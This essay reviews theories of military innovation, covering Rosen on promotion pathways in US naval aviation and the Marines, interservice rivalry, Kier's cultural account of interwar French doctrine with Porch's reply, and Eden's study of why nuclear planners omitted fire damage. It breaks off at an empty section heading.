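Rosen distinguishes peacetime innovation from wartime innovation and from the development of new technology. He argues that peacetime innovation begins with a structural change in the security environment, meaning a lasting change in the conditions under which a service would have to fight, such as new territory to defend or the spread of a new kind of weapon. Officers can recognize such a change without knowing much about a particular enemy. American intelligence on the Japanese navy was poor in the 1920s, and van Tol notes that the U.S. Navy's war gamers usually gave Japan's aircraft the same characteristics as their own. The war gamers could still work out that a war with Japan would take the fleet thousands of miles from friendly airfields.

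Respected senior officers then develop a theory of victory. By Rosen's definition, which The Strategy Bridge's *Interwar Airpower, Grand Strategy, and Military Innovation* quotes, this is an account of the coming war and of the way to win it. A theory of victory therefore includes a threat model. Officers test the theory in games and exercises.

An organization has to turn the theory into critical tasks, the things people must be able to do for the theory to work. "Use air power at sea" is too general to train for, but a crew can practice getting a full load of aircraft off a deck before the enemy's aircraft arrive.

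Finally, senior officers create a promotion pathway, a way for people who practice the new tasks to reach senior rank. Ambitious junior officers notice who gets promoted, so if specialists in the new work never command anything, the able ones will leave it. When its sponsor retires, nobody with any rank will be left to defend it. Rosen doubts that civilians can order lasting change because they don't usually decide who gets promoted, though they can protect or speed up an effort that has already started.

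If he is right, the threats a service takes seriously in twenty years will depend partly on which majors it promotes now. The process is slow, because officers who enter a new specialty at 25 won't run the service until they are in their fifties.

### Naval aviation under Moffett

War games at the Naval War College in the early 1920s suggested that carriers would strike in pulses, since their aircraft had to return and refuel between attacks. The side that struck first would have a great advantage, and its best target would be the enemy's carriers. Captain Joseph Reeves, who ran the college's tactics department, concluded that a carrier's power depended on how many aircraft it could have in the air at once.

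In 1925 Reeves took command of the battle fleet's aircraft. According to Naval Gazing (2025), a naval history site, he opened with a lecture telling his pilots that their command "lacks a coordinated set of tactics". He then gave them a list of questions to answer by experiment. Working on the Langley, a coal ship converted into a carrier, they found ways to launch and land more aircraft. By 1926 the Navy counted the ship as an operational unit.

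Reeves was not a pilot. By the mid-1920s the law required the commanders of carriers, seaplane tenders and naval air stations to be aviators, but no career aviator was yet senior enough for the largest commands. The Navy therefore ran an observer's course that taught older officers about flying and qualified them under the law. Young pilots could expect to be given those commands later. Rosen describes similar classes in the US Army of the 1950s, which brought more senior officers into aviation as the Army developed helicopter warfare. Such courses solve a common problem in new specialties, where the experts are too young to command and the commanders know too little about the field.

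Moffett ran the bureau from 1921 until his death in 1933, long enough to protect Reeves and influence the advancement of junior officers. He rejected proposals for a separate naval aviation corps because he remembered when the Navy's engineers had their own corps and thought the separation had handicapped them. The Navy chose its aviators from line officers, who were eligible to command ships, and by 1925 it required them to serve three years at sea first. "Hell, we won't secede from the Navy," Moffett told a group of aviators, adding that if they were half as good as they thought, they would take it over. Ernest King, who succeeded him at the bureau, led the whole Navy for most of the Second World War.

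This is Rosen's best case, but the events don't follow his order neatly, because the promotion pathway came well before the theory of victory was complete. When the Navy created the pathway, most officers still expected carriers to support the battleships. Van Tol dates the mature idea of carriers as an independent striking force to 1944. He also finds no record that the college studied operations with several carriers during the 1930s, which puzzles him because Reeves commanded the entire fleet in the middle of that decade.

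The pathway was valuable anyway because it kept a growing group of officers in aviation while engines and bombs were still too weak to sink a battleship reliably. Those officers were in senior posts when the technology improved. An armed force that can't tell which war is coming could create similar pathways for several specialties at once, which would take far fewer resources than adopting a doctrine for each. It would have to promote some people whose specialty turned out not to matter.

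### Ellis, Russell and the Marine Corps

A war in the Pacific would also require bases, and Japan held many of the islands where the fleet could build them. After the Allied failure at Gallipoli in 1915, many officers thought landing on a defended shore was close to suicidal. In 1921 Earl Ellis, a Marine staff officer, wrote a plan for capturing islands in Micronesia that set out the kinds of troops and equipment such landings would need. He died in 1923 while traveling in the islands.

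The head of the Marine Corps had approved Ellis's plan, but most of the Corps's active work over the next decade was policing Haiti and Nicaragua, and officers built their reputations there. The Navy Department didn't create the Fleet Marine Force, a standing force for landings, until December 1933. Around the same time, the Marine Corps Schools stopped classes so that staff and students could write a landing manual. Rosen gives most of the credit for making the mission permanent to General John Russell, who championed the new force and became commandant in 1934. That year the Corps also began promoting officers by selection instead of seniority, which let its leaders favor those who were good at the new work.

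The twelve years between the plan and the force suggest that a good threat model can have little effect until careers depend on it. But the Corps also had troops to spare and needed a purpose for them, because the last Marines had left Nicaragua in January 1933. Russell's reforms might have achieved much less five years earlier.

### The Royal Navy without its aviators

Britain began with a large lead in naval aviation. In 1917 a Royal Navy pilot made the first deck landing on a ship under way, and by 1918 the navy had ordered a ship designed from the start as a carrier. Sims told Congress in 1921 that he understood the British to be superior in the air "to an extraordinary degree". *Doctrinal Innovation in the Royal Naval Air Service* (Abbatiello, 2009) describes how three officers, Samson, Longmore and Williamson, worked out new uses for aircraft at sea with almost no experience to draw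 on.

All three moved to the RAF in 1918, along with nearly everyone else in naval aviation. An officer who wanted to fly now had to make a career in a service whose leaders promoted believers in strategic bombing. Those who stayed in the navy had better routes to senior rank than aviation. Many of them were enthusiastic about aircraft, but mainly for finding the enemy fleet and directing gunfire at it. No group of admirals emerged who had built their careers around carriers and could argue for a more ambitious use of aircraft.

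The navy regained control of its carrier aircraft shortly before the war, too late to produce such a group. This case fits Rosen's theory well, and so does Japan's. The Japanese navy created a career path and a separate department for aviation, and by 1941 it was a leader in carrier warfare. Posen's theory can't easily explain that result, because Japanese civilians had little control over the navy.

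But Van Tol lists several other British disadvantages. The Royal Navy's early carriers held few aircraft, and it had no money to replace them. It did not routinely test ideas in games, as the American war college did. The RAF controlled the supply of aircraft and consistently opposed larger carrier air groups because every aircraft at sea meant one fewer for its bomber force. With fewer aircraft, British officers had fewer chances to discover what a mass attack could do. Even an officer like Moffett might have made slow progress under those conditions. Nobody can say how much of the gap between the two navies came from officers' careers and how much from ships and money.

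The later history complicates the contrast further. In *The Development of the Angled-Deck Aircraft Carrier*, Hone, Friedman and Mandeles try to explain why the Royal Navy, rather than the US Navy, first developed the angled flight deck, the steam catapult and the optical landing aid. These inventions made it practical to operate fast jets from ships. By then the US Navy had had a promotion pathway for aviators for about 25 years, while the Royal Navy's was new. Perhaps such a pathway matters more for deciding that carriers are worth having than for solving an engineering problem.

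### Does promotion come before success or after it?

The dates for American carriers are evidence against the objection that Rosen has cause and effect backwards. On that objection, services promote people in fields that are already doing well, so a new pathway may only be a sign that an innovation has succeeded. The law on aviation commands came before the large carriers Lexington and Saratoga joined the fleet, and more than fifteen years before carriers won a battle. The Marine case is less clear, since the new force and the promotion reform arrived almost together.

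The same law is a different problem for Rosen's argument that civilians can't create lasting change because they don't control promotion. Congress used it to reserve those commands for aviators. Moffett had cultivated members of Congress and shaped much of what they did for aviation, so politicians weren't imposing a policy on a hostile service. But a later admiral could have closed the pathway more easily if it had depended only on Moffett's influence. Civilians may be most useful when they write a reformer's personnel rules into law.

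*Operationalizing Sea Power*, a study of US Navy doctrine from 1946 to 2016, finds that civilian intervention and bureaucratic politics play a part but don't seem to produce lasting change by themselves, because organizations return to their preferred approach when outside pressure stops. Doctrines lasted when they suited the service's culture and leaders kept paying attention to them. A promotion pathway is one way to maintain that attention after the original leaders have left.

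Clare (2026), a retired Navy captain, argues in *Delegate to Innovate* that the great American weapons successes of the Cold War came from giving one person authority that many officials normally share. This was faster than waiting for a generation of younger officers to rise through the ranks. Admiral Hyman Rickover had the first nuclear submarine in service about five years after the Navy decided to pursue nuclear propulsion. General Bernard Schriever's long-range missiles and Admiral William Raborn's Polaris, a missile fired from submarines, took about as long.

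Rickover is a particularly difficult case for Rosen. He was abrasive, had powerful friends in Congress, and became an admiral in 1953 only after the Navy had twice passed him over and senators had objected. He fits the definition of a maverick better than almost anyone, and he succeeded. But he also created a promotion pathway, because he spent the next three decades personally choosing the officers who would run nuclear ships.

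Clare's first condition for success is an operational problem with no existing solution, so someone must already have decided which danger matters. Concentrated authority can help produce a solution faster, but it doesn't help with that decision.

### Innovation from below

In all these accounts, people near the top make the important decisions, but soldiers also change how they fight without waiting for permission. German crews in the Spanish Civil War turned their 88 mm anti-aircraft guns on tanks and found them very effective. In a 1937 review of anti-tank weapons, the army nevertheless dismissed the gun for that purpose, but the 88 later became one of the most feared anti-tank weapons of the Second World War.

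Research on this kind of change has grown quickly since 2006, mostly because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Griffin welcomes the work but reports good reasons for caution. Sergio Catignani, studying the British army in Afghanistan, found that clever improvisation by units can reduce the pressure on the institution to learn. Nina Kollars studied soldiers in Vietnam and Iraq who armored and armed their own trucks to protect convoys. Their informal networks solved the immediate problem but did not necessarily produce permanent change.

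Rosen's theory explains this rather well. A sergeant can invent a better truck, but only senior officers can create a career path for experts in convoy defense. In an army that relies on improvisation, the knowledge may leave with the people who have it, and soldiers in the next war will then have to learn it again.

Ukraine is a harder case for Rosen's theory. Mykyta Zhuiko, a Ukrainian colonel, argues in Small Wars Journal's *Shaping the Modern Adaptation and Innovation Model* (2026) that Rosen's view that major innovation happens mainly in peacetime no longer holds. Ukrainian units began by using commercial drones to make up for Russia's greater numbers. Volunteers and small units tried out tactics, combat showed within days which ones worked, and the government paid to expand the successful ones. In February 2024, two years after the full-scale invasion, Ukraine established the Unmanned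 Systems Forces as a separate branch. That meets Rosen's test for a major innovation, which requires a new combat arm or a fundamental change in how an existing one fights.

Zhuiko concludes that Rosen correctly described slower, industrial-age armed forces but that his timescales no longer apply. Zhuiko says Rosen wanted career paths for mavericks, but Rosen wanted them for ordinary ambitious officers who take up the new work. Ukraine looks less like an exception to Rosen's theory on that reading. Robert Brovdi, a businessman before the war, led a drone unit that became a model for the new branch, and he took command of the branch in 2025. People who practiced the new way of fighting reached senior rank in about three years instead of twenty or thirty.

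Ukraine also didn't have to choose which enemy to prepare for, because one had already invaded. Its soldiers were looking for better ways to fight that army, and every attack gave them evidence about what worked. A peacetime service choosing between several possible wars gets no such feedback, so Rosen's slower process may still describe how it chooses. Nobody yet knows whether drone officers will keep their influence when the fighting ends and older branches want their budgets back.

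### How rivalry changes the threats that services claim

American naval officers organized their aviation partly to keep it away from a rival. Such competition can also change which dangers a service talks about, because a service that wants a mission needs a threat to justify it. For example, a navy that wants money for missile submarines has good reason to point out that an enemy could destroy bombers on the ground, while the air force that owns the bombers has reason to say less about that danger.

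Cote (1996), in *The politics of innovative military doctrine*, compares two submarine missiles to see how much rivalry between the services matters. The Navy developed Polaris in the 1950s and Trident II later in the Cold War, both at times when American leaders worried that a Soviet attack could destroy the Air Force's land-based nuclear weapons. Both missiles were better than the land-based weapons of their day. The Navy built Polaris as an alternative to the Air Force's weapons, in fierce competition with it, and the Air Force then made its own forces harder to destroy. By the time of Trident II, the services were cooperating. The Navy presented the missile as an addition to the land-based force, and the Air Force's weapons stayed as vulnerable as before.

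The comparison is useful because the danger was similar both times, while relations between the services differed. Cote finds that rivalry explains the results better than civilian pressure or bargaining within the Navy does. But two cases from different decades can't rule out other explanations. For example, the Air Force may have had cheaper ways to protect its weapons in 1960 than it did later. Cote also describes the link in the Trident case as somewhat weaker.

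Rivalry produced much less variety in the dispute over Thor and Jupiter. In the mid-1950s the Air Force developed Thor and the Army developed Jupiter, both missiles with a range of about 1,500 miles. Both burned liquid fuel, stood in fixed positions above ground, and were meant for the same kind of target. The secretary of defense assigned the operation of such missiles to the Air Force in 1956, but development of both continued, and the United States deployed both in Europe. Having two designs gave some insurance against one failing, but the missiles were similar and exposed to the same surprise attack, so having both did little to widen the range of threats the country could meet. The Navy was at first a partner in Jupiter but left to build Polaris, which was safer to keep in a submarine and much harder for an enemy to find.

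The Navy and the Air Force had already clashed in 1949, largely over how to fight the Soviet Union, then the popular threat. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Revolt of the Admirals* traces that dispute to the 1920s and 1930s, when the Navy tried to limit how far Army aircraft could patrol off the coast. After the government canceled a very large carrier that the Navy wanted partly to launch aircraft with atomic bombs, admirals publicly attacked the Air Force's new bomber and plans for atomic war. The next war began in Korea in 1950, and the United States fought it without nuclear weapons.

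Rival services often prepare for the same threat because a share of a large budget can be worth more than all of a small one. Suppose a government will spend $10 billion on a popular threat and $2 billion on a neglected one, and that services preparing for the same threat share its money equally. If two services both choose the popular threat, each gets $5 billion, so neither will move to the neglected threat for $2 billion. A service would gain by moving only if more than five services were sharing the $10 billion. With just two services, the government could get one to move by offering more than $5 billion for the neglected threat.

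In practice, services don't share the money for a popular threat equally, and a small service may expect to get almost none of it. The Marine Corps could not hope to beat the Army in competing for large land wars, so it had a strong reason to claim island landings, which few others wanted. That rivalry gave the United States a capability it badly needed after 1941. Rivalry is more likely to widen the range of threats covered when a service has to find an unclaimed threat to survive, or when it can win money by exposing a weakness in a competitor's plans, as with Polaris.

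Rivalry can also leave a threat neglected after one service has won control of the mission. The RAF fought to keep control of naval aircraft and then gave them little money or talent. To outsiders, the RAF appeared to be responsible for the mission, which made it harder for the navy to argue that nobody was preparing for the threat.

Cote concludes that civilian leaders can deliberately use competition between services to produce new doctrine. To get doctrine for a danger that the services would otherwise ignore, the leaders would have to notice the danger first and then fund responses to it. In the 1950s the money went to nuclear weapons, and even the Army redesigned its divisions around them, but no service seriously tried to prepare for guerrilla war.

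## Organizational culture and organizational frames

Elizabeth Kier thinks scholars need to explain how officers decide what would be good for their service, rather than assume that officers know, as explanations based on careers and budgets do. In 1936 General Maurice Gamelin, the head of the French army, asked for nine billion francs, and a left-wing government gave him fourteen because it thought nine was too little. The British army was the poorest of Britain's three services and had pioneered fast tank warfare in the 1920s, so it had a good reason to ask for money for an offensive tank war. Instead, it chose a defensive doctrine and sidelined the officers who wanted massed tanks.

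Kier argues in *Imagining War* (1997) that an armed force's organizational culture shapes what its officers think the force's interests are. This culture consists of members' shared beliefs about what their work is and how to do it properly. Armies with similar equipment and enemies can differ in these beliefs, so Kier rejects Posen's claim that officers generally prefer the offensive.

Kier explains doctrine in two stages. Politicians set limits on the army, such as how long conscripts serve, mostly because they worry about who holds power at home. Officers then design a doctrine within those limits, but they seriously consider only the options their beliefs allow. The same law could therefore lead two armies to different doctrines.

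### Why France shortened military service

French politicians had argued since the nineteenth century about what kind of army was safe to have at home. The Right remembered the workers' uprising of 1848 and the Paris Commune of 1871. It wanted conscripts to serve at least two years, because it thought only long service would make them obey orders in a domestic crisis. The Left feared soldiers who had learned that kind of obedience. Both sides thought a shorter term was enough to teach a man to use his weapons.

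Parties of the left and center won control of parliament in 1924, and in 1928 they cut military service to one year. Léon Blum, the Socialist leader, had warned that longer service would endanger "republican liberties". Kier finds that the Left shortened service for reasons unrelated to Germany.

Knowing who represented the workers was not enough to predict their positions on military policy. The British Left opposed conscription as an attack on individual liberty. The French Left liked part-time militias, but American labor leaders distrusted them because state governments used them to break strikes.

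### What officers thought conscripts could do

French war plans in the 1920s were offensive. If war came, the army meant to strike into Germany at once and split it in two. When Marshal Philippe Pétain proposed a continuous line of fortifications, several famous generals objected. Ferdinand Foch said that building a "Wall of China" would commit France to defeat. By 1929, however, the plans were plainly defensive.

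The popular explanations don't fit that date well. Hitler did not take power until 1933, so German rearmament can't have caused the change. The slaughter at Verdun in 1916 can't have caused it alone either, since officers who survived it kept planning attacks for a decade. France wanted British support just as much when it was planning to attack, which weakens Posen's suggestion that it stayed on the defensive to keep that support.

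The army blamed the shorter service. Its officers believed that only long-serving professionals could carry out an attack. Pétain called the professional army "above all an offensive instrument", and General Maxime Weygand said a militia could not handle modern equipment. They thought one-year conscripts could hold a position or advance a short way on a fixed timetable under close control, which the French called the methodical battle. Kier argues that the law did not require this doctrine. France had the money for armored divisions and knew what the Germans were writing about them.

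Even the army's best-known dissenter shared the belief. In 1934 Charles de Gaulle, then a lieutenant colonel, proposed an armored force of 100,000 professionals, each serving six years, that could strike into enemy territory immediately. Although he knew that parliament would not accept a professional force, he did not suggest using conscripts instead. Left-wing writers asked when the commander of such a force would march on Paris. The high command objected that the force would split the army in two. De Gaulle then became a maverick in Posen's sense by enlisting the politician Paul Reynaud, and the army dropped him from the promotion list.

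### Would another army have attacked?

If Kier is right, an army with a higher opinion of conscripts would have kept an offensive doctrine after 1928. The best evidence comes from before the First World War, when French intelligence reported that Germany would put reserve troops in the front line of an attack. The high command dismissed the reports because it did not believe anyone could use reservists that way, and it underestimated the German attack by twenty corps, or at least 680,000 men. No army gains by undercounting its enemy, so the belief was probably sincere. The belief was also at least fifteen years older than the doctrine Kier uses it to explain.

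The German example is inconclusive because German infantry reservists in 1914 had usually completed two years of active service and were better trained than the men France would have after 1928.

Germany between the wars is a closer comparison. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Military Culture Does Matter* (1999) attributes the victory of 1940 largely to changes in the German army's culture in the early 1920s, when Hans von Seeckt was its chief. But the Versailles treaty had limited Seeckt to a small force of long-service professionals, much like the one de Gaulle later wanted. Those professionals trained the conscripts whom Germany began calling up in 1935. The German army's success suggests that conscripts can attack if professionals have spent years preparing to lead them. France had professional officers too, but it had not spent the 1920s preparing them to lead conscripts in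 attack.

French negotiators at Versailles wanted Germany to have a conscript army because they feared a professional one more. The British prime minister, David Lloyd George, feared the millions of trained men that conscription would eventually produce, and his view prevailed. Kier uses the episode to show that two governments with the same interest can draw opposite conclusions from it. The episode also suggests that the French belief about professional soldiers had some merit.

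France's return to two years of service in 1935 was close to a natural experiment, and the doctrine stayed defensive. If one-year service had been the main obstacle to an offensive doctrine, at least some senior officers should have reconsidered the doctrine. Kier's defenders could reasonably answer that most of the wartime army would still have been reservists who had served only a year, and that doctrine changes slowly. But a theory that allows for long delays is harder to test.

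The French army had other reasons to favor defense. The historian Robert Doughty's *The Seeds of Disaster* describes an army that expected the next war to resemble the last part of the previous one. Much of French industry lay near the eastern border, and a falling birth rate meant fewer soldiers. A general with no prejudice against conscripts might still have wanted to protect the factories first. But a French report in the early 1920s had argued for attacking because France, with its smaller population and weaker industry, would lose a long war. Since the same weakness was used to support both doctrines, the army's low opinion of conscripts probably influenced the choice, but it is unlikely to have been the only reason.

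### Porch's reply

In *Military "Culture" and the Fall of France in 1940*, the military historian Douglas Porch (2000) disputes Kier's claim that doctrine led to the defeat. He thinks the French and British failed to carry out their doctrines effectively. The German breakthrough near Sedan cut off the armies in Belgium, and France signed an armistice six weeks after the attack began. Porch judges that few defeats have been as rapid or as unexpected, and the surprise is a reason to doubt that anyone could have predicted the defeat from the manuals of 1929.

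The French and the Germans each had about 2,400 tanks, by Doughty's count in *De Gaulle's Concept of a Mobile, Professional Army*. The Germans massed theirs, and Doughty thinks the French failed to do so because they did not see what mechanized warfare could do. That is closer to Kier's view than to Porch's. *Trying Not to Lose It* puts more weight on planning, and argues that an army with a poor doctrine needed an excellent plan, which Gamelin did not have. He could have kept the same doctrine and held his main reserve behind the center of the line, but he sent it toward the Netherlands.

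Historians can't always separate doctrine from execution. German infantry crossed the Meuse near Sedan on May 13, and the French tanks and infantry ordered to counterattack did not do so until the next morning, when German tanks were crossing too. A historian could attribute the delay to the slowness of particular commanders, or could say that officers trained for the methodical battle had learned to wait until everything was in place.

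Porch (2022), in *France in the Age of Total War*, describes armed forces that struggled to agree on a coherent plan of defense because they were divided by rivalries under Gamelin's uncertain direction. If that is right, some of what Kier attributes to shared beliefs resulted from unresolved disagreement.

Porch's argument weakens Kier's account of what followed from France's choice of doctrine more than her account of the choice itself. Kier could be right that officers' beliefs ruled out an offensive doctrine even if, as Porch argues, a defensive one would have held the Germans had it been executed competently. In that case, the French army's culture limited its choices but did not lead it to a disastrous one.

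### Reading culture back from the outcome

Saying that an army stayed behind its fortifications because it had a defensive culture explains nothing if the only evidence for the culture is that the army stayed there. In *Culture Clash*, Desch (1998) reviewed cultural theories of security policy and concluded that they may usefully supplement explanations based on power and foreign threats but are unlikely to replace them. One of his complaints was that culture is hard to define and measure.

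Duffield, Farrell and colleagues (1999) reply in *Isms and Schisms* that power is no easier to measure than culture. John Duffield argues that a claim about a single country's culture is testable as long as it implies something observable. He points to Germany and Japan. Balance-of-power scholars began predicting in 1990 that both would seek nuclear weapons, but by 1999 neither had. Duffield credits their political cultures, but both countries also still had American protection, which could also explain the outcome. The example is therefore better evidence against the prediction than for the influence of culture.

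Kier tries to avoid circular reasoning by looking for an army's beliefs in its manuals, academy courses, journals and internal letters, and by asking which ideas its members treat as taboo. This helps, but a historian who already knows what happened in 1940 can find a quotation to support almost any theory. Some of Kier's quotations are also weak evidence of what the speakers believed. When Weygand said in 1932 that the army was much less prepared to fight than it had been in 1914, the generals had already lost the argument over conscription and had an obvious motive for saying that one-year soldiers were of little use. The mistake about German reservists before 1914 is much better evidence, because it did serious harm and came before that argument.

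### What a frame is

In *Whole World on Fire* (2004), Stanford University researcher Lynn Eden asks why American planners spent more than half a century predicting the blast damage from nuclear weapons while leaving out the fire damage. Officers' beliefs about soldiering don't explain this omission very well. Eden's explanation is the organizational frame, an organization's settled way of deciding what counts as a problem and what counts as a solution. The fuller definition that Hughes (2006) quotes in *Comments on Lynn Eden's Whole World on Fire* also covers how people represent a problem and what requirements a solution has to meet.

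Culture concerns identity and proper conduct. A French officer who thought little of conscripts had a view of what a real soldier was, and he would have had to rethink his own profession to give it up. A frame concerns which problems people measure and solve. Two officers who disagree about the purpose of an air force can use the same table of blast damage without noticing that it omits fire damage. Frames exist partly in formulas, databases and job descriptions, so they can outlast the beliefs of the people who set them up.

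Organizational culture and organizational frames overlap in practice. In *Response to My Critics*, Eden (2006) describes a briefing on the American nuclear war plan at which someone in the audience asked how many people it would kill. The officer replied, "What we're talking about here is counter-military operations," and carried on. The question broke an unwritten cultural rule about how people behave at briefings. But the frame may also have played a part, because the planners' formulas did not include civilian deaths and the officer may have had no figure to give.

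### How planners learned to predict blast

Eden's account begins with the US Air Force's doctrine of precision bombing, which meant picking out particular targets, such as factories, and destroying them. American bombers had burned down much of Tokyo in 1945, and planners could also study the fires at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. But after the war they went back to thinking of a target as a structure to knock down, and fire, which spreads over a whole district, did not fit that view.

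The choice of problem then affected whom the planners hired. Harold Brode, a physicist who had spent decades studying nuclear blast, discussed Eden's book in an exchange of letters in the magazine *Physics Today*. In *Book Review on Fire*, Brode (2005) confirms that civil engineers who understood how structures respond to sudden loads had an important role in early targeting work. No comparable fire experts took part.

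The data also came to focus on blast rather than fire. The US Strategic Bombing Survey sent teams to Hiroshima and Nagasaki with instructions to measure blast damage. According to Brode, some who wrote the survey were annoyed that fire had made this harder. They still recorded the fire damage in detail, but planners soon had newer data from nuclear tests, which mostly left it out. John Lewis, who planned nuclear tests for the Department of Defense until 1974, describes them in another letter in Physics Today's *Book Review on Fire*. Engineers tested ignition separately from the effect on structures because they did not want the two to interact. Most of the structures they built at the test sites were simplified to suit their theories, unlike real Japanese buildings. As test results replaced the data from Japan, fire "faded in importance".

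Engineers had plenty of data on blast, so they could build good models of it. They had already derived a simple method from the Japanese buildings for calculating when an important part of a structure would fail, and Lewis says planners were still using it in 2005. Brode spent the first few decades of his career refining predictions of blast. He thinks early targeting plans might have been different if anyone had put the same effort into predicting fire.

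By then most people in the field believed that nobody could predict fire damage, because it depended on the weather and too many other things. The belief had some basis, since researchers who modeled fire spreading from one building to the next found that the outcome depended on many local details. Brode and another physicist, Theodore Postol, argued that this was the wrong scale for a large nuclear weapon, which starts fires across a wide area almost at once. The heated air rises and draws in strong winds, so the fires merge, and the total area that burns depends much less on any one building.

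The planners' belief was therefore partly self-reinforcing. They funded little research on predicting fire because they thought prediction was impossible, and the lack of good predictions seemed to confirm this. This did not require a conspiracy, and Brode and Lewis both say they were too closely involved to have missed one. Lewis calls what happened "group-think". People who choose problems partly by whether they can measure progress, as some AI safety researchers do, could fall into the same habit.

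### How much the omission mattered

Stanford FSI's *Lynn Eden's book offers hot lessons from Cold War* quotes Eden's estimate that a nuclear firestorm "would extend two to five times farther than blast damage", which means 4 to 25 times the area if both areas are roughly circular. Eden is describing larger weapons exploding in or near cities, and thinks the estimate holds in most weather, including most rain and snow. The the main example in Eden's book, *Whole World on Fire*, is a 300-kiloton bomb over the Pentagon, about twenty times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Atomic Archive's 2005 review, which has the same title, says about 45 to 60 square miles would burn, a radius of about four miles if the area were circular.

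Planners who left out fire damage would order more weapons than they needed. Eden (2020) explains in *U.S. Planning for Pandemics and Large-Scale Nuclear War* that planners work toward a figure called damage expectancy, such as at least a 90 percent chance of severely damaging each target of a certain kind. If a simulation gives only 70 percent, they can assign more warheads or different ones. Suppose one warhead has a 70 percent chance of destroying a factory by blast. Two independent warheads then have a 91 percent chance, because both fail only 9 percent of the time (0.3 × 0.3). But if including fire would raise the chance for a single warhead to 90 percent, one is enough, and leaving out fire doubles the number of warheads assigned to that target.

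The real effect on the size of the arsenal is harder to estimate, because fire doesn't help destroy targets such as missile silos. But Eden concludes that the United States built far more warheads, and far more destructive ones, than its war plans needed. Leaving out fire damage could also mislead a president choosing a supposedly limited attack, because the damage estimate would be much too low.

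### The attempt to include fire

By the 1980s Brode and a small group of colleagues had a method for predicting fire damage that planners could have used alongside their blast calculations. The targeting agencies nearly adopted it in the early 1990s, but they kept asking for more work and decided against it in 1992.

In *Book Review on Fire*, Zimmerman (2005) cites passages from Eden's book that contain some of their reasons. Officials asked whether the difference in damage was large enough to justify the time and cost. Vice Admiral Michael Colley called fire "gravy," saying the attack was already very devastating without it.

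That answer makes sense if the planner's job is to guarantee a minimum level of damage, because fire is uncertain and can only add to the total. But leaving fire out requires extra warheads, which someone else pays for, and causes damage beyond the target that the planner's figure does not count. On this reading, the proposal gave a better estimate of total damage, while the planners wanted a guaranteed minimum. Eden thinks the frame explains the decision, but a cautious official might have made the same decision without it.

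Two critics proposed explanations from above or outside the organization. The historian Thomas Hughes suspected that planners found mass fire too horrible to think about, or feared that the public would. Eden had considered this but found no special sensitivity about fire among the military, and no fear that the details of the calculations would get out. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson thought Eden had paid too little attention to presidents and their policies. Eden replied that presidential directives left the military wide freedom in calculating damage, and that she saw no sign that the first Bush administration's outlook led to the 1992 decision.

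### The dispute in Physics Today

The harshest review of *Whole World on Fire* came from Peter Zimmerman (2005), a physicist at King's College London, who accused Eden of seeing a conspiracy where there was only a government agency working under secrecy, pressure and inertia. He also argued that Eden had made blast look weaker compared with fire by choosing a low explosion. A planner who wants to flatten a city explodes the bomb high in the air, because the shock wave that reflects off the ground strengthens the blast. Zimmerman added that blast had destroyed a far larger area than fire at Hiroshima.

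Zimmerman wrongly described the example as a 100-kiloton bomb at ground level. Eden (2005) replied in *Book Review on Fire* that she had written about a 300-kiloton bomb at 1,500 feet, and that she had argued "vigorously" against explaining the omission by organizational interests, let alone by a conspiracy. Zimmerman apologized but maintained that the comparison was unfair. For blast effects to be comparable, the height of the explosion has to rise with the cube root of the bomb's power. The 15-kiloton Hiroshima bomb exploded at about 1,800 feet, so a bomb twenty times as powerful should explode about 2.7 times as high, or close to 5,000 feet.

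The calculation is correct, but it assumes that the attacker wants to maximize blast damage across the city. Brode points out that the Pentagon has several levels below ground, and 1,500 feet is a sensible height for destroying the building itself. Zimmerman's objection is a good reason to treat the ratio of fire to blast with care, since the ratio changes with the height of the explosion and the kind of damage that counts, but it does much less to explain why planners left fire out altogether.

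Zimmerman's own account makes the omission more puzzling. He learned in 1980, as a rule of thumb, that weapons above about 100 kilotons are mainly useful for starting fires, and he notes that the physicist Hans Bethe had made the same point about very large weapons by 1950. If this was common knowledge, ignorance can't explain why planners left out fire. Zimmerman's better argument is that nobody had a reliable method for calculating fire damage before the 1980s. Brode disagrees. Eden's book quotes him as saying that planners could have included fire in 1948, 1954 or 1958, though he had reason to think well of fire prediction. In any case, the lack of a method can't explain the 1992 decision.

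Zimmerman also objected to Eden's comparison with engineering failures such as the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, which collapsed in a moderate wind in 1940. He wrote that engineers learned quickly from such disasters, while the targeting agencies did not change for five decades. This difference is real and probably explains much of why the blast frame lasted. Engineers can learn from a collapsed bridge what their calculations left out, but no nuclear war ever tested the planners' tables. In her last letter, Eden wrote that her book is about professionals who, by concentrating on some problems, become less able to see others.

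Eden's stronger claim still depends on the physics. She told her critics that she treated the science of mass fire as settled because Postol and Brode had convinced her, and admitted that this was a risk. If they are wrong and fire is unpredictable, the planners were right to leave it out of their calculations. A more modest claim would still hold, that the planners put far less effort into studying fire than blast. Brode and Lewis both support that from their own experience.

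### What culture and frames have to predict

For culture to explain a choice, we need evidence that the organization held the relevant belief, and that evidence must be independent of the choice and preferably predate it. The belief should also let us predict what the organization would do if circumstances changed. Kier's account meets the first requirement well because of the French mistake about German reservists, but it meets the second less well because French doctrine hardly changed when two-year service returned. A stronger test would compare two armies that lost their long-service soldiers at about the same time but held different beliefs about conscripts. If both became defensive, the beliefs did not matter much.

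If we know an organization's frame, we should be able to predict which new information it will accept. Hughes prefers the idea of organizational momentum, the tendency of a large organization to keep going in the same direction. But momentum would make planners slow to adopt any new method. If Eden is right, they should have adopted small improvements in blast prediction fairly easily while resisting a fire method that cost about the same and made a larger difference. The history she describes seems to fit this, although nobody has compared the costs of the proposals.

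Planners' estimates of unintended damage would also help test whether they left out fire because they were cautious. A cautious planner who has to be sure of destroying a factory leaves out fire, but one who has to spare the town next to it should assume that the fire will spread. The American military was concerned about unintended damage in the 1990s. If its planners left fire out of those estimates too, caution can't have been the reason.

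Other countries' war plans could provide another test, since planners with a different bombing doctrine faced the same physics. Eden asked historians about British plans and asked a few retired Russian generals about Soviet ones. One Russian answer seemed promising but became less clear when she asked for details.

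## How armed forces can find out early that they are preparing for the wrong war

Most armed forces have a milder version of the nuclear planners' problem, because the best evidence about their preparations comes from the war itself. Some have tried to get evidence sooner by changing what they measure, playing out the next war in games, appointing someone to argue against the official view, or listing the assumptions behind a plan and watching for signs that one is failing. These methods have often produced the right warning, but getting commanders to act on it has been harder.

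### Watching the wrong number

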